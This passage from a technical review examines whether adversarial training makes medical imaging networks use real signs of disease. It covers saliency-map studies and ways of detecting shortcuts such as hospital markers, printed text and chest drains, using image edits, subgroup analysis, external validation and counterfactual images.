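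On corrupted images, adversarial training gave the best results on four of the five tasks. The exception was again PneumoniaMNIST, where the network trained only on non-robust features performed well. A pattern that an attacker can reverse may still survive blur or random noise, because these don't push every pixel in the most harmful direction.

The study used 32-by-32-pixel images and one convolutional network design. Doubling ε to 8/255 lowered the robust networks' accuracy on unaltered images slightly further but didn't change the overall pattern. Mouton and colleagues also note that they didn't train any network on damaged images, though doing so might have narrowed the gap without adversarial training.

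A more serious limit is that the gains in the table could come from shortcuts. Blurring an X-ray blurs both the lungs and the hospital's marker, but the marker stays on the same patients' images. A network that looked only at the marker would therefore do well on corrupted X-rays, probably better than one that relied on the faint haze of early pneumonia, which noise can easily hide. Adversarial training could make a network rely more on shortcuts, as the theory predicts in some cases, and still produce these gains. To rule that out, researchers would need to test the network on images in which the shortcut is no longer correlated with the disease. Mouton and colleagues themselves recommend testing on independently collected data.

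### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

The most detailed clinical study of adversarial training includes such a test for chest X-rays. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50s on 191,027 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans, and 6,691 patches from lung CT scans. Their ε was 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels. This is a third of the limit Mouton and colleagues used, so the networks could still use fainter patterns.

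The study compared ordinary training, adversarial training and a variant that changes how the network normalises its activations. In batch normalisation, a layer takes each activation, subtracts its average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. It then rescales and shifts the result by two learned numbers. Attacked images can produce different activations from clean ones. If an activation averages 2 on clean images and 5 on attacked ones, a batch with equal numbers of both averages 3.5, and subtracting that centres neither group on zero.

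The variant, dual batch normalisation, keeps two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images. All the other weights are shared. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,\gamma;\,x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\gamma';\,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the shared weights, γ for the clean set of normalisation layers and γ′ for the attacked set.

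Han and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. With one set of normalisation layers, adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on the two smaller data sets and lowered it less on the X-rays. With two sets of layers, they found no significant difference from ordinary training on any of the three data sets. But the X-ray test set had only 202 images, and they counted a difference as significant only if *p* was below 0.001, so they could have missed a moderate loss. For pneumonia, which is rare in CheXpert, both kinds of adversarially trained network were less accurate and less stable than the ordinary one.

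The researchers also compared how similar the activations in different layers were. In the network with one set of normalisation layers, the first 35 layers carried nearly the same information, suggesting that much of the network's depth was wasted. In the dual network, the path for clean images resembled an ordinary network, and the path for attacked images resembled the conventional robust one. The dual network's equal accuracy may therefore come from one path and its robustness from the other. A hospital doesn't know whether an incoming X-ray has been attacked, so it can't tell which path to use.

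Han and colleagues tested their CheXpert-trained networks on 22,433 X-rays from another institution. The dual network did better than the conventional robust one and about as well as the ordinary one, though it was slightly worse at detecting enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue.

The robust networks showed no clear advantage at the new institution, although they should have had one if adversarial training had replaced one hospital's shortcuts with signs of disease. This doesn't prove that they relied on shortcuts, since the two collections also differ in their pixel intensities, and robust networks may need more data. But it is a reason not to use the large gains on blurred and noisy images to predict performance at another hospital.

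### How six radiologists rated the saliency maps

Han and colleagues then asked six radiologists to judge the networks' saliency maps, which were plain input gradients of the loss with extreme values clipped. Each radiologist rated maps for 100 images from each data set, from 0 (no relation between the map's bright spots and the disease) to 5 (a clear relation). The table shows the mean ratings.

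| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The differences among the three kinds of map are far too large to be due to chance, but even the best averages, those of the dual network, are only moderate. All three fall between 2 (a doubtful, moderate correlation in the rating guide) and 3 (a definite but partial one).

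On knee MRI, adversarial training alone hardly helped. The maps frequently highlighted fluid in the joint instead of the torn ligament. Fluid often accompanies a tear but has other causes, so those maps deserved a low score even if the network used the fluid.

To check whether any altered training images would have the same effect, the researchers also trained networks on X-rays with random pixel noise. One radiologist rated 100 maps from each network, and the average ratings were 1.14 with weak noise, 1.35 with strong noise and 2.14 with adversarial training. Adversarial changes evidently have some effect that random ones don't. But both noise-trained networks scored well above the 0.57 that the six radiologists had given the ordinary network, so part of the improvement may not require adversarial changes.

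These ratings measure plausibility, or how well each map matched the radiologists' knowledge of what disease looks like. Nobody removed the disease from an image, or moved it, to see whether the network's answer changed. The low ratings for the ordinary networks are just as hard to interpret. As on BlockMNIST, these networks may have used the right evidence and had misleading gradients, and they diagnosed at least as well as the robust ones. The researchers also don't specify in the main text which of the dual network's two paths produced its maps. If it was the attacked path, the radiologists were judging a different computation from the one that makes an accurate diagnosis.

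Han and colleagues leave open whether such maps would make diagnosis more accurate or reliable.

### Comparing maps with marked findings

Other researchers have compared saliency maps with findings that someone marked beforehand, which makes the comparison less dependent on a reader's impression.

In *Learning Interpretable Features via Adversarially Robust Optimization*, Khakzar, Albarqouni and Navab (2019) used 112,120 chest X-rays, including 880 test images with boxes drawn around at least one of eight findings. They trained an ordinary network until it stopped improving, then continued training it with single-step attacks of up to 0.005 on half of the images. For each network, they computed class activation maps, coarse heat maps built from the activations of the last convolutional layer. They kept the brightest part of each map and measured its overlap with the box by dividing the area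 the two shared by the total area they covered.

The robust network's maps matched the boxes better for enlarged hearts, pneumonia and infiltration (a hazy density in the lung). They matched worse for nodules, and the two networks were close on the other four findings. Khakzar and colleagues also saw that training with a larger ε shifted the saliency maps towards the most conspicuous feature of an image, which might explain the worse match for nodules, which are small spots. A clinician looking for early lung cancer would care more about nodules than enlarged hearts.

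In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) studied fractures using five robust networks from RobustBench and one ordinary network, all trained on ImageNet photographs. They froze every layer except the last, which they retrained to separate fractured from healthy bones in X-rays. In 69 images, orthopaedic surgeons marked the points that mattered for the diagnosis. The researchers then counted how many of those points fell within the brightest pixels of each saliency map. They attacked the networks with ten steps of PGD at ε = 4/255. The table uses their labels for the networks.

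| Network | Accuracy under attack | Marked points in the brightest 5% of pixels | Marked points in the brightest 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 87.0% | 31.7% | 62.7% |
| Swin | 82.2% | 26.0% | 59.1% |
| NIG | 79.5% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Revisiting | 78.9% | 33.3% | 60.9% |
| Light | 69.4% | 17.5% | 40.5% |
| Ordinary network | 0% | 10.4% | 25.8% |

The brightest 5% and 15% of a random map would cover 5% and 15% of the points. All the robust networks covered much more than that, and more than the ordinary network. But coverage didn't closely track robustness. The network called Revisiting ranked fourth under attack but first for coverage in the brightest 5%. Coverage also depended on the type of map. With integrated gradients, the ordinary network covered 3.6% of the points, slightly fewer than a random map would.

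Najafi and colleagues conclude that robustness makes a network's attention more like a surgeon's. Their comparison can't separate the effect of robustness from that of network design, because the robust networks include modern transformers and the ordinary one is an older ResNet. It also provides little evidence about what adversarial training does on medical images, since the networks learned their robust features from photographs and the researchers trained only the final weighted sum to recognize fractures. The 69 images are the test set's fractures that remained after the researchers removed duplicates and rotated copies, so the 506 test images contain far fewer than 506 independent cases.

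### Hairs, dark patches and printed text

Two studies that report better maps also show robust networks highlighting things that have nothing to do with the disease.

In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18s on 2,400 photographs of skin lesions to distinguish melanoma from two harmless conditions. They limited the Euclidean size of each attack, ε, and recommend a limit of 4 for images of this size, which is about 2.6 grey levels per colour value if spread evenly. The robust networks' saliency maps were sharper than those of standard networks and lay mostly inside the lesion. For some melanomas, the maps followed the variation in colour that dermatologists look for.

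In other pictures, the robust networks' maps highlighted hairs or dark patches, or showed only noise. The training ε had a large effect on the maps. For one picture, the map of a network trained with ε = 1 showed mainly the hairs, while the maps of networks trained with larger ε showed the lesion. At ε = 8 and above, the maps became very noisy. The ε that gave the clearest map often differed from picture to picture. Two networks trained identically except for the random order of the images also gave noticeably different maps.

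This makes it risky to take such a map as evidence that the model reasons like a dermatologist. The researchers judged the maps by eye, and anyone who can choose among several values of ε after seeing the maps will find one that gives a good-looking map. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge these failures and warn that a clear map could make doctors overconfident.

They also retrained the later layers of a robust network in the ordinary way. Retraining about half of the network raised accuracy by 3 points and made the maps less noisy. So the maps can look clean without the whole network being robust, and the retrained layers could combine the early features in any way that predicted the label.

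In *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training*, Yang, Bennett and Duncan (2023) give the clearest example of a shortcut that survives adversarial training. They sorted 33,920 X-rays from ten repositories into COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy. When images come from many sources, text printed on them can reveal the source and therefore the likely diagnosis.

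In Yang and colleagues' examples, the heat maps of both the ordinary and the robust VGG19 network highlighted the printed text as evidence for COVID-19. The robust network's map also highlighted parts of the lung. They take this as a sign that robust networks are less affected by text, and the map does suggest that the network also uses lung tissue. But the map still highlighted the text, even though adversarial training was supposed to leave only meaningful features. The attack used in training could change a pixel by only about 5 grey levels, too little to affect such text. Covering the text and recording the change in the network's output would have shown how much the text mattered.

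In this study, six ordinary networks scored between 46% and 69% under attack, while their robust versions scored between 92% and 95%, with little or no loss on unaltered images. But the attack took only a single step, and the robust VGG19 scored slightly higher under attack (92.70%) than without it (92.44%). A competent attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The difference is within the study's margin of error, so the attack had no measurable effect on this network, but a stronger one might have.

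### Small and large networks

The link between robustness and a focused map also weakens when network size changes. In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) trained networks of five sizes on chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans.

Without adversarial training, the smallest network was by far the most robust. On chest X-rays, it scored 96.43% without an attack and 88.37% under PGD, compared with 96.90% and 0.83% for a ResNet-50. The researchers argue that large networks are needlessly complex for such tasks and draw the boundary between classes too close to the images. They used only gradient-based attacks, so gradient masking may explain some of the small network's advantage.

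They then trained the four ResNets adversarially. The table compares the smallest and largest of these, at an attack size chosen separately for each kind of image.

| Images | ResNet-8, no attack | ResNet-8, PGD | ResNet-50, no attack | ResNet-50, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 94.0% | 82.1% | 89.9% | 61.1% |
| Skin lesions | 88.1% | 82.4% | 89.6% | 74.9% |
| Retinal scans | 78.1% | 47.3% | 88.7% | 68.0% |

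ResNet-8 was more robust than ResNet-50 on chest X-rays and skin lesions. But after adversarial training, ResNet-50's saliency maps were more concentrated on the relevant anatomy for all three kinds of image, while ResNet-8's extended into areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. This is weak evidence against the idea that the more robust network will also have the more sensible map, because the researchers compared the maps by eye.

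### Genes known in advance

Nobody has a complete list of the features a network should use in medical images, but researchers can specify such a list when they simulate biological data. Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023), in *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, trained networks to identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. They began with a simulation of 2,700 cells and 1,200 genes, in which they fixed 65 key genes in advance.

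There is no standard ε for gene activity, so the researchers looked for a value that caused many errors but left the groups of similar cells intact. Then they trained a network on the original cells and an attacked copy of each. They applied six explanation methods to this network and to an ordinary one, took the 20 genes each method ranked highest for each cell type, and counted the key genes among them. The methods found more key genes with the adversarially trained network for most of the nine cell types, and for almost all of them when the researchers combined the six methods by vote.

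This is better evidence than a radiologist's rating, because the right answer doesn't depend on what looks convincing. It still allows two explanations. The adversarially trained network may have relied more on the key genes, or it may have used the same genes as the ordinary network but been easier for the six methods to interpret. All six approximate the network with a linear formula around each input, and adversarial training makes a network closer to linear there. Setting the key genes to their average values and measuring how much accuracy each network loses would help distinguish the two explanations.

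Sadria and colleagues also tried the method on real data from the developing mouse hippocampus, with 18,231 cells of 14 types. Of the 59 top-ranked genes, 50 were already known to matter, either in that type of cell or in the development of neurons generally. The second criterion is easy to meet for genes from brain tissue, and the researchers don't report a comparable count for an ordinary network, so most of the evidence for the method comes from the simulation.

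### Medical foundation models

Since about 2023, much of the work in medical imaging has moved to foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks. They are as easy to attack as the smaller networks. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single faint noise pattern that disrupts several pathology models when added to any tissue image, so an attacker with such a pattern doesn't need to know which model a hospital uses.

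Adversarial training works on these larger systems too, at least against the attacks researchers have tried. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model that answers written questions about images. The study used nearly 89,000 medical questions about eight kinds of image. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Version of the model | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
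|---|---|---|
| Before medical training | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary medical training | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Adversarial medical training | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial medical training, with written reasoning | 91.5% | 84.5% |

Ordinary medical training raised accuracy by 17 points on unaltered images and lowered it by 33 points under attack. This fits the idea that a network gains accuracy on a narrow task partly by learning non-robust features. Adversarial training gave up less than 3 points of the gain on unaltered images, a smaller loss than Mouton and colleagues found on tissue slides and retinal scans. The two studies differ in almost every respect, so model size may not explain the smaller loss.

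The last row is for a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It scored two points higher under attack, which Pramana and colleagues see as a sign that interpretability and security support each other. Such a small gap is weak evidence for that, and written reasoning, like a saliency map, can be plausible without being faithful. During training, a second model rewarded the reasoning for being coherent and clinically sound, which makes it more plausible, but the reward didn't measure whether the model's answer depended on the reasons it gave. The researchers tested only PGD attacks on the image and acknowledge that other attacks, including ones aimed at the reasoning, might work better.

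*Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025) describes a form of adversarial training for tissue slides that needs no diagnostic labels. The network learns which image patches come from the same slide and which slides come from the same patient, while an attacker tries to confuse it. On brain-tumour images, the method improved robustness by 54.31% on average against attackers with full access to the network. Against attackers without access, performance fell by 3–4%, compared with 25–30% for the baseline. However, patches from the same slide share staining and scanner, so a network could learn to match them by those traces instead of the tissue.

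If robustness learned on one kind of image carried over to others, it would save a lot of effort. *Aloe-Vision* (2026), which presents a pair of medical vision-language models, tested this by giving a model an extra round of training on attacked fracture X-rays alone, then evaluating it on kinds of image that this round had not included.

Most robustness tests of these large models use corruptions instead of attacks. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applied 40 kinds of corruption, 28 of them specific to medicine, to eight kinds of medical image. For the two segmentation models, which outline organs or tumours, nine of the 15 most damaging corruptions were specific to medicine, so a test with only general corruptions such as blur and compression would have missed many of the worst cases. The way developers adapted the models had the largest effect. With LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small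 number of added weights, corruptions did nearly twice as much harm as when developers retrained the whole model.

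## How can one find out whether a medical model uses signs of disease?

Researchers have often found shortcuts in medical models only after the models had achieved excellent scores. Two studies of chest X-rays show how they did so and why no single test would have been enough.

### A pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a convolutional network on X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

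At the two training hospitals, pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH's. Scoring each patient by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, without using the images, still gave an AUC of 0.861.

A rough calculation explains this figure. If the test images had the same pneumonia rates as the full collections, about 92% of those with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. When an image with pneumonia is paired at random with one without, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH in 74% of pairs, and ranking by the hospital's pneumonia rate puts these in the correct order. In another 25% of pairs, both images are from the same hospital, and guessing ranks half of these correctly, which brings the total to 0.86.

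Knowing which hospital patients come from doesn't help to rank them within that hospital. The network's AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 among the NIH's. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than in either training hospital alone, so the 0.931 figure was the misleading one.

Another network, trained to name the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heat maps highlighted the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. But covering the tokens might not have helped. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions each identified the hospital with at least 95% confidence. (Each region's score also draws on the surrounding image, so some regions may have picked up the token from a distance.)

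Training at a single hospital would not have avoided the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated inpatient from emergency X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

To test whether the model relied on the hospital because pneumonia rates differed, the researchers built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

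| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did better at the training hospitals, and worse in Indiana, when the hospital more strongly predicted the diagnosis. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is strong evidence that the network used a shortcut.

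### COVID-19 classifiers that relied on markers and positioning

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers got X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. In a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Joseph Janizek calls this worst-case confounding, because a network can reach a perfect score by recognising which collection an X-ray came from.

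DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), reproduced this approach. They combined 408 COVID-19 images, many of them cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. They built a second data set from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain, and expected it to contain fewer shortcuts because all its images came from one region.

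Networks trained on either data set reached an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same set. On images from the other set, the AUC was 0.76 or 0.70, depending on which set the networks were trained on. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half their advantage over guessing.

The researchers checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. Some infected patients have normal X-rays, so the researchers also tried counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

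Saliency maps, which suggest what a network is using, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-right markers, printed arrows, the diaphragm and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained a pair of image generators to make X-rays of uninfected patients look like those of infected patients, and the reverse. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

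### Editing one part of the image

A saliency map or a generated image can only suggest that a model uses a shortcut. To test this, researchers change one feature of the image, leave the rest alone, and record how the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. In another uninfected patient's X-ray, they moved the shoulders into the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the COVID-19 images. The table shows the network's raw scores converted into probabilities.

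| Edit | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patient's X-ray gets the uninfected patient's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Uninfected patient's X-ray gets the infected patient's marker | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Uninfected patient's shoulders moved to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control, the researchers replaced 1,000 random patches of the same size in each case, and at most four had a larger effect than the real edit. This control matters because any pasted patch leaves unusual marks in an image, and a network may react to those marks.

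The new marker raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for one patient from about one in a million to almost one in two. Yet none of the three edits moved the estimate for an image across 50%, which suggests that the network combined several cues. These are examples from individual images, so they show that the network can use a marker, but not how often the marker determines the diagnosis.

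The same method can test whether a medical model uses signs of disease. To test a pneumonia classifier, researchers would replace the opacity with healthy-looking lung, then make an equally large change elsewhere in the image. If the classifier uses the opacity, the first edit should lower its predicted probability of pneumonia much more than the second.

This test can miss a shortcut when an image contains redundant evidence. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia if it detects either an opacity or a hospital's marker. On an image that has both, removing just one doesn't change the output, so the classifier seems to ignore both. Researchers need to test all four combinations of opacity and marker, including a healthy lung with the marker and a diseased lung without it.

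Passing this test shows only that a classifier responds to something in the edited region, which could be the opacity or a faint pattern removed with it. And researchers can test only for shortcuts they have thought of.

### Testing at other hospitals and within subgroups

External validation can expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of, as long as those shortcuts don't work at the new hospital. For example, it exposed shortcuts in the COVID-19 classifiers before anyone had examined the classifiers' use of markers.

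But a drop in performance can have many causes. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. The second set included patients from up to 11 months after the first set ended. A new shortcut could explain such a drop, but so could changes in the disease, its treatment or the patients who came for X-rays.

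Good performance elsewhere does not rule out shortcuts either, because some of them work at many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The networks still achieved an AUC of about 0.95 or higher on the outside data set. If more men than women come to hospital with COVID-19 in both places, a classifier could gain accuracy in both by recognising men.

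Subgroup analysis, which measures performance separately for men and women, for each scanner, or for each department, can catch some of these shortcuts. For example, researchers scored the pneumonia classifier separately at Mount Sinai and the NIH. Within a subgroup, the shortcut is the same for everyone, so it can't separate the sick from the healthy. The analysis only works if someone has recorded the shortcut, and small subgroups give imprecise results.

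### Comparing saliency maps with radiologists' outlines

One can check a saliency map against an expert's outline of the disease. The largest such comparison described here is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), which tested seven saliency methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own so that the maps' errors could be compared with normal disagreement between experts.

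The researchers scored each method by how much its maps overlapped the reference outlines, as Khakzar and colleagues had done with boxes, and by its hit rate, the share of images in which the map's brightest point fell inside the outline. The best method, a type of class activation map called Grad-CAM, scored on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists on overlap and 29.4% lower on hit rate. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hit rate.

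The maps sometimes did better than the radiologists. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the maps' overlap with the reference was 56.1% higher. But for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, which the network detected very well (AUC 0.969), the map's brightest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases.

A network can hardly detect a pacemaker that well without using the pacemaker or something closely tied to it, so I suspect the maps were wrong there. Grad-CAM's maps had only 14 by 14 cells, which the researchers stretched over images about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell covered about 143 pixels in each direction, which is far too coarse for a thin tube.

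Saporta and colleagues point out that one can't tell from a poor score whether the model or the map has failed. If the map has failed, as the ordinary networks' gradients did on BlockMNIST, a hospital could reject a sound model. Researchers still use the same outlines to score newer methods, as in *MedicalPatchNet* (2026).

A good score has a similar weakness: the map and the disease are in the same place, but a shortcut may be there too. Maps and image edits can also lead to different conclusions. In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) found that adversarially trained networks' maps concentrated more on the objects in photographs than ordinary networks' maps. Moayeri and colleagues had earlier added noise to objects and backgrounds and found that robust networks were relatively less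 sensitive to the objects than ordinary networks.

### Checking that explanations stay stable

If two X-rays look identical and receive the same diagnosis, a clinician would expect the same explanation for both. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested whether ten explanation methods meet this expectation on skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

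Their attack tries to change the explanation without changing the diagnosis. It first finds the set *P* of pixels that the original map ranks highest, then looks for a small change δ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} I_i(x+\delta)+\lambda\,L\big(x+\delta,f(x)\big),\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

Here *I<sub>i</sub>* is the importance that the map assigns to pixel *i*. The first term lowers the importance of the top pixels, and the second penalises any move away from the original diagnosis. The researchers used ε = 2/255, or two grey levels.

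They compared the maps before and after the attack with SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. They also used their own measure, which compares small neighbourhoods instead of single pixels, so a map still scores well if its bright spots move by a pixel or two. The table shows results for chest X-rays.

| Network and explanation method | SSIM | Neighbourhood agreement |
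|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain gradient | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50, SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer, AttnLRP | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Vision transformer, LibraGrad | 0.27 | 0.58 |

The choice of measure can change the conclusion about which explanation method is more stable. SmoothGrad was twice as stable as the plain gradient when measured by SSIM, but the two were equally stable when measured by neighbourhood agreement. The choice of explanation method mattered just as much. For the same transformer, attacks aimed at the explanation maps hardly changed AttnLRP's maps but changed LibraGrad's a great deal.

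Ordinary image damage can also alter a model's explanations. Reducing the contrast of skin photographs lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy only from 91% to 90%, but the structural similarity (SSIM) between its SmoothGrad maps for the original and altered photographs was 0.62, where 1 means identical.

An unstable map is a poor basis for choosing where to take a biopsy, but a stable map can still tell us little about what the model uses. A map that always highlighted the hospital's marker would be stable, and so would one that traced the image's edges regardless of the model, as some popular methods nearly do.

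### Counterfactual images judged by physicians

Saliency maps are especially hard to interpret in dermatology because colour, texture and pattern all occupy the same patch of skin. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used counterfactual images to examine five skin-cancer classifiers, including two from smartphone apps.

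For each classifier, the researchers trained generators to turn a photograph into two similar images, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. They modified an existing method so that the generator changed a feature only if the change moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. Comparing the two generated images with each other, instead of with the original, also helped avoid mistaking the generator's artifacts for features that the classifier used.

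Two dermatologists then independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which image the classifier considered malignant. In each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. Across thousands of images, these lists showed which visible features tended to change with each classifier's answer.

Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and dermatologists use it too. Several classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the photograph's colour balance. Skin texture might be medically relevant, since it can show sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma, but colour balance depends largely on the camera and lighting.

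How often a difference appears doesn't show how much it affects the classifier's output. A slight change in colour balance might alter the output more than an obvious change in pigment. The dermatologists could also list only the differences they could see. Ordinary classifiers use patterns too faint for people to notice, and a generator could change these patterns along with the pigment. To check whether the pigment itself matters, researchers could change only the pigment and see whether the output still changed.

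Robust classifiers can help make counterfactual images with visible changes, as earlier work on photographs suggested. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, used them to guide a diffusion model that adds or removes signs of eye disease. Their robust classifiers were considerably less accurate than the ordinary ones, so the researchers combined the two. At each step, they used the robust classifier's gradient, but if it was more than a fixed angle from the ordinary classifier's gradient, they rotated it back to within that angle.

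Experts could not tell the generated photographs of the retina from real ones, though they could identify generated retinal scans more often than chance. The researchers intend such images partly for teaching, where realism matters most. Realism isn't enough for an audit, because a diffusion model that has learned that two kinds of lesion usually appear together may include both in an image, even if the classifier responds to only one.

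Other classifiers can check large numbers of counterfactuals more easily than physicians can. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026) describes a test in which three classifiers, built on different foundation models, judged altered images of colorectal tumours. Their outputs generally moved in the intended direction. But all three had learned from the same collection of slides, so they might rely on the same shortcuts.

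### Removing the image from a vision-language model

A vision-language model can use a shortcut outside the image. If a question mentions a smoker with weight loss and a cough, the model may answer "lung cancer" without using the X-ray.

One can test whether a model uses the image by asking it the same questions with the correct image, with no image and with another patient's image. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the right images and 65% without any. The images add only 15 percentage points, so the 80% is a poor measure of how well the model reads X-rays. Using another patient's image is a stricter test, because a model that uses the image should change its answer when the new image shows a different disease.

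Results for an older model, GPT-4V, show why the test is needed. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), Huppertz and colleagues gave it 206 clinical images. Its first diagnosis was correct for 8.3% of them without clinical context and 29.1% with it. Its 412 responses contained 258 findings that were not in the images.

The text evidently helped greatly, but it may have done so by helping the model interpret the image, as it would help a radiologist. A third condition, with the text but no image, would show how many diagnoses came from the text alone.

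If accuracy collapses without the image, the model needs the image. It may still need it only for the hospital's marker.

### A pneumothorax classifier that may detect chest drains

In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly collapses. On an X-ray, the edge of the lung may appear as a thin, faint line. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is much easier to see. Zech and colleagues warned that a classifier might learn to detect the drain and then miss patients in the emergency department who don't have one yet. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifier performance on two large X-ray collections fell when the researchers excluded images with drains.

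A hypothetical classifier reports a pneumothorax whenever it detects a drain. Its test set has 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them with a pneumothorax. Of those 100 patients, 80 have a drain, and 18 of the other 900 have one for other reasons. The classifier is right on 962 X-rays, finds 80% of the pneumothoraces and gives a false alarm for only 2% of the other patients.

Checking the classifier's results separately for patients with and without a chest drain would show that it relies on drains. Of the 902 patients without one, 20 have a pneumothorax, and the classifier misses them all. A classifier that could find half of such cases would miss all 20 only about once in a million tests. Testing the classifier at another hospital probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because doctors there also treat pneumothorax with drains.

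A real classifier would probably use both the drain and the lung, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose it finds 10 of the 20 untreated cases. It may miss the others because they have no drain. But doctors tend to insert drains for larger pneumothoraces, so the untreated ones may be harder to see, and even a classifier that ignored drains could do worse on them. Editing the images would help separate these explanations. If digitally removing the drain from treated patients' X-rays makes the classifier miss the pneumothorax, while removing a similar-looking strip elsewhere does not, the classifier relies on the drain.

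The table shows how the pure drain detector would fare on each test.

| Test | Would it expose the drain detector? |
|---|---|
| External validation, all patients together | Probably not, if the new hospital uses drains in the same way |
| Separate results for patients with and without drains | Yes, if someone has recorded the drains |
| Removing the drain, or adding one to a healthy patient's X-ray | Yes, with a control for the editing itself |
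| Covering the whole side of the chest | No, because this hides the drain and the disease together |
| Comparing saliency maps with outlines of the pneumothorax | Not reliably, since the drain often runs through the outlined area |
| Checking that saliency maps stay stable | No, because a map can highlight the drain every time |
| Counterfactual images judged by physicians | Probably, if the generator can draw drains and changes only what affects the output |
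| Removing the whole image | No, because the drain disappears with it |

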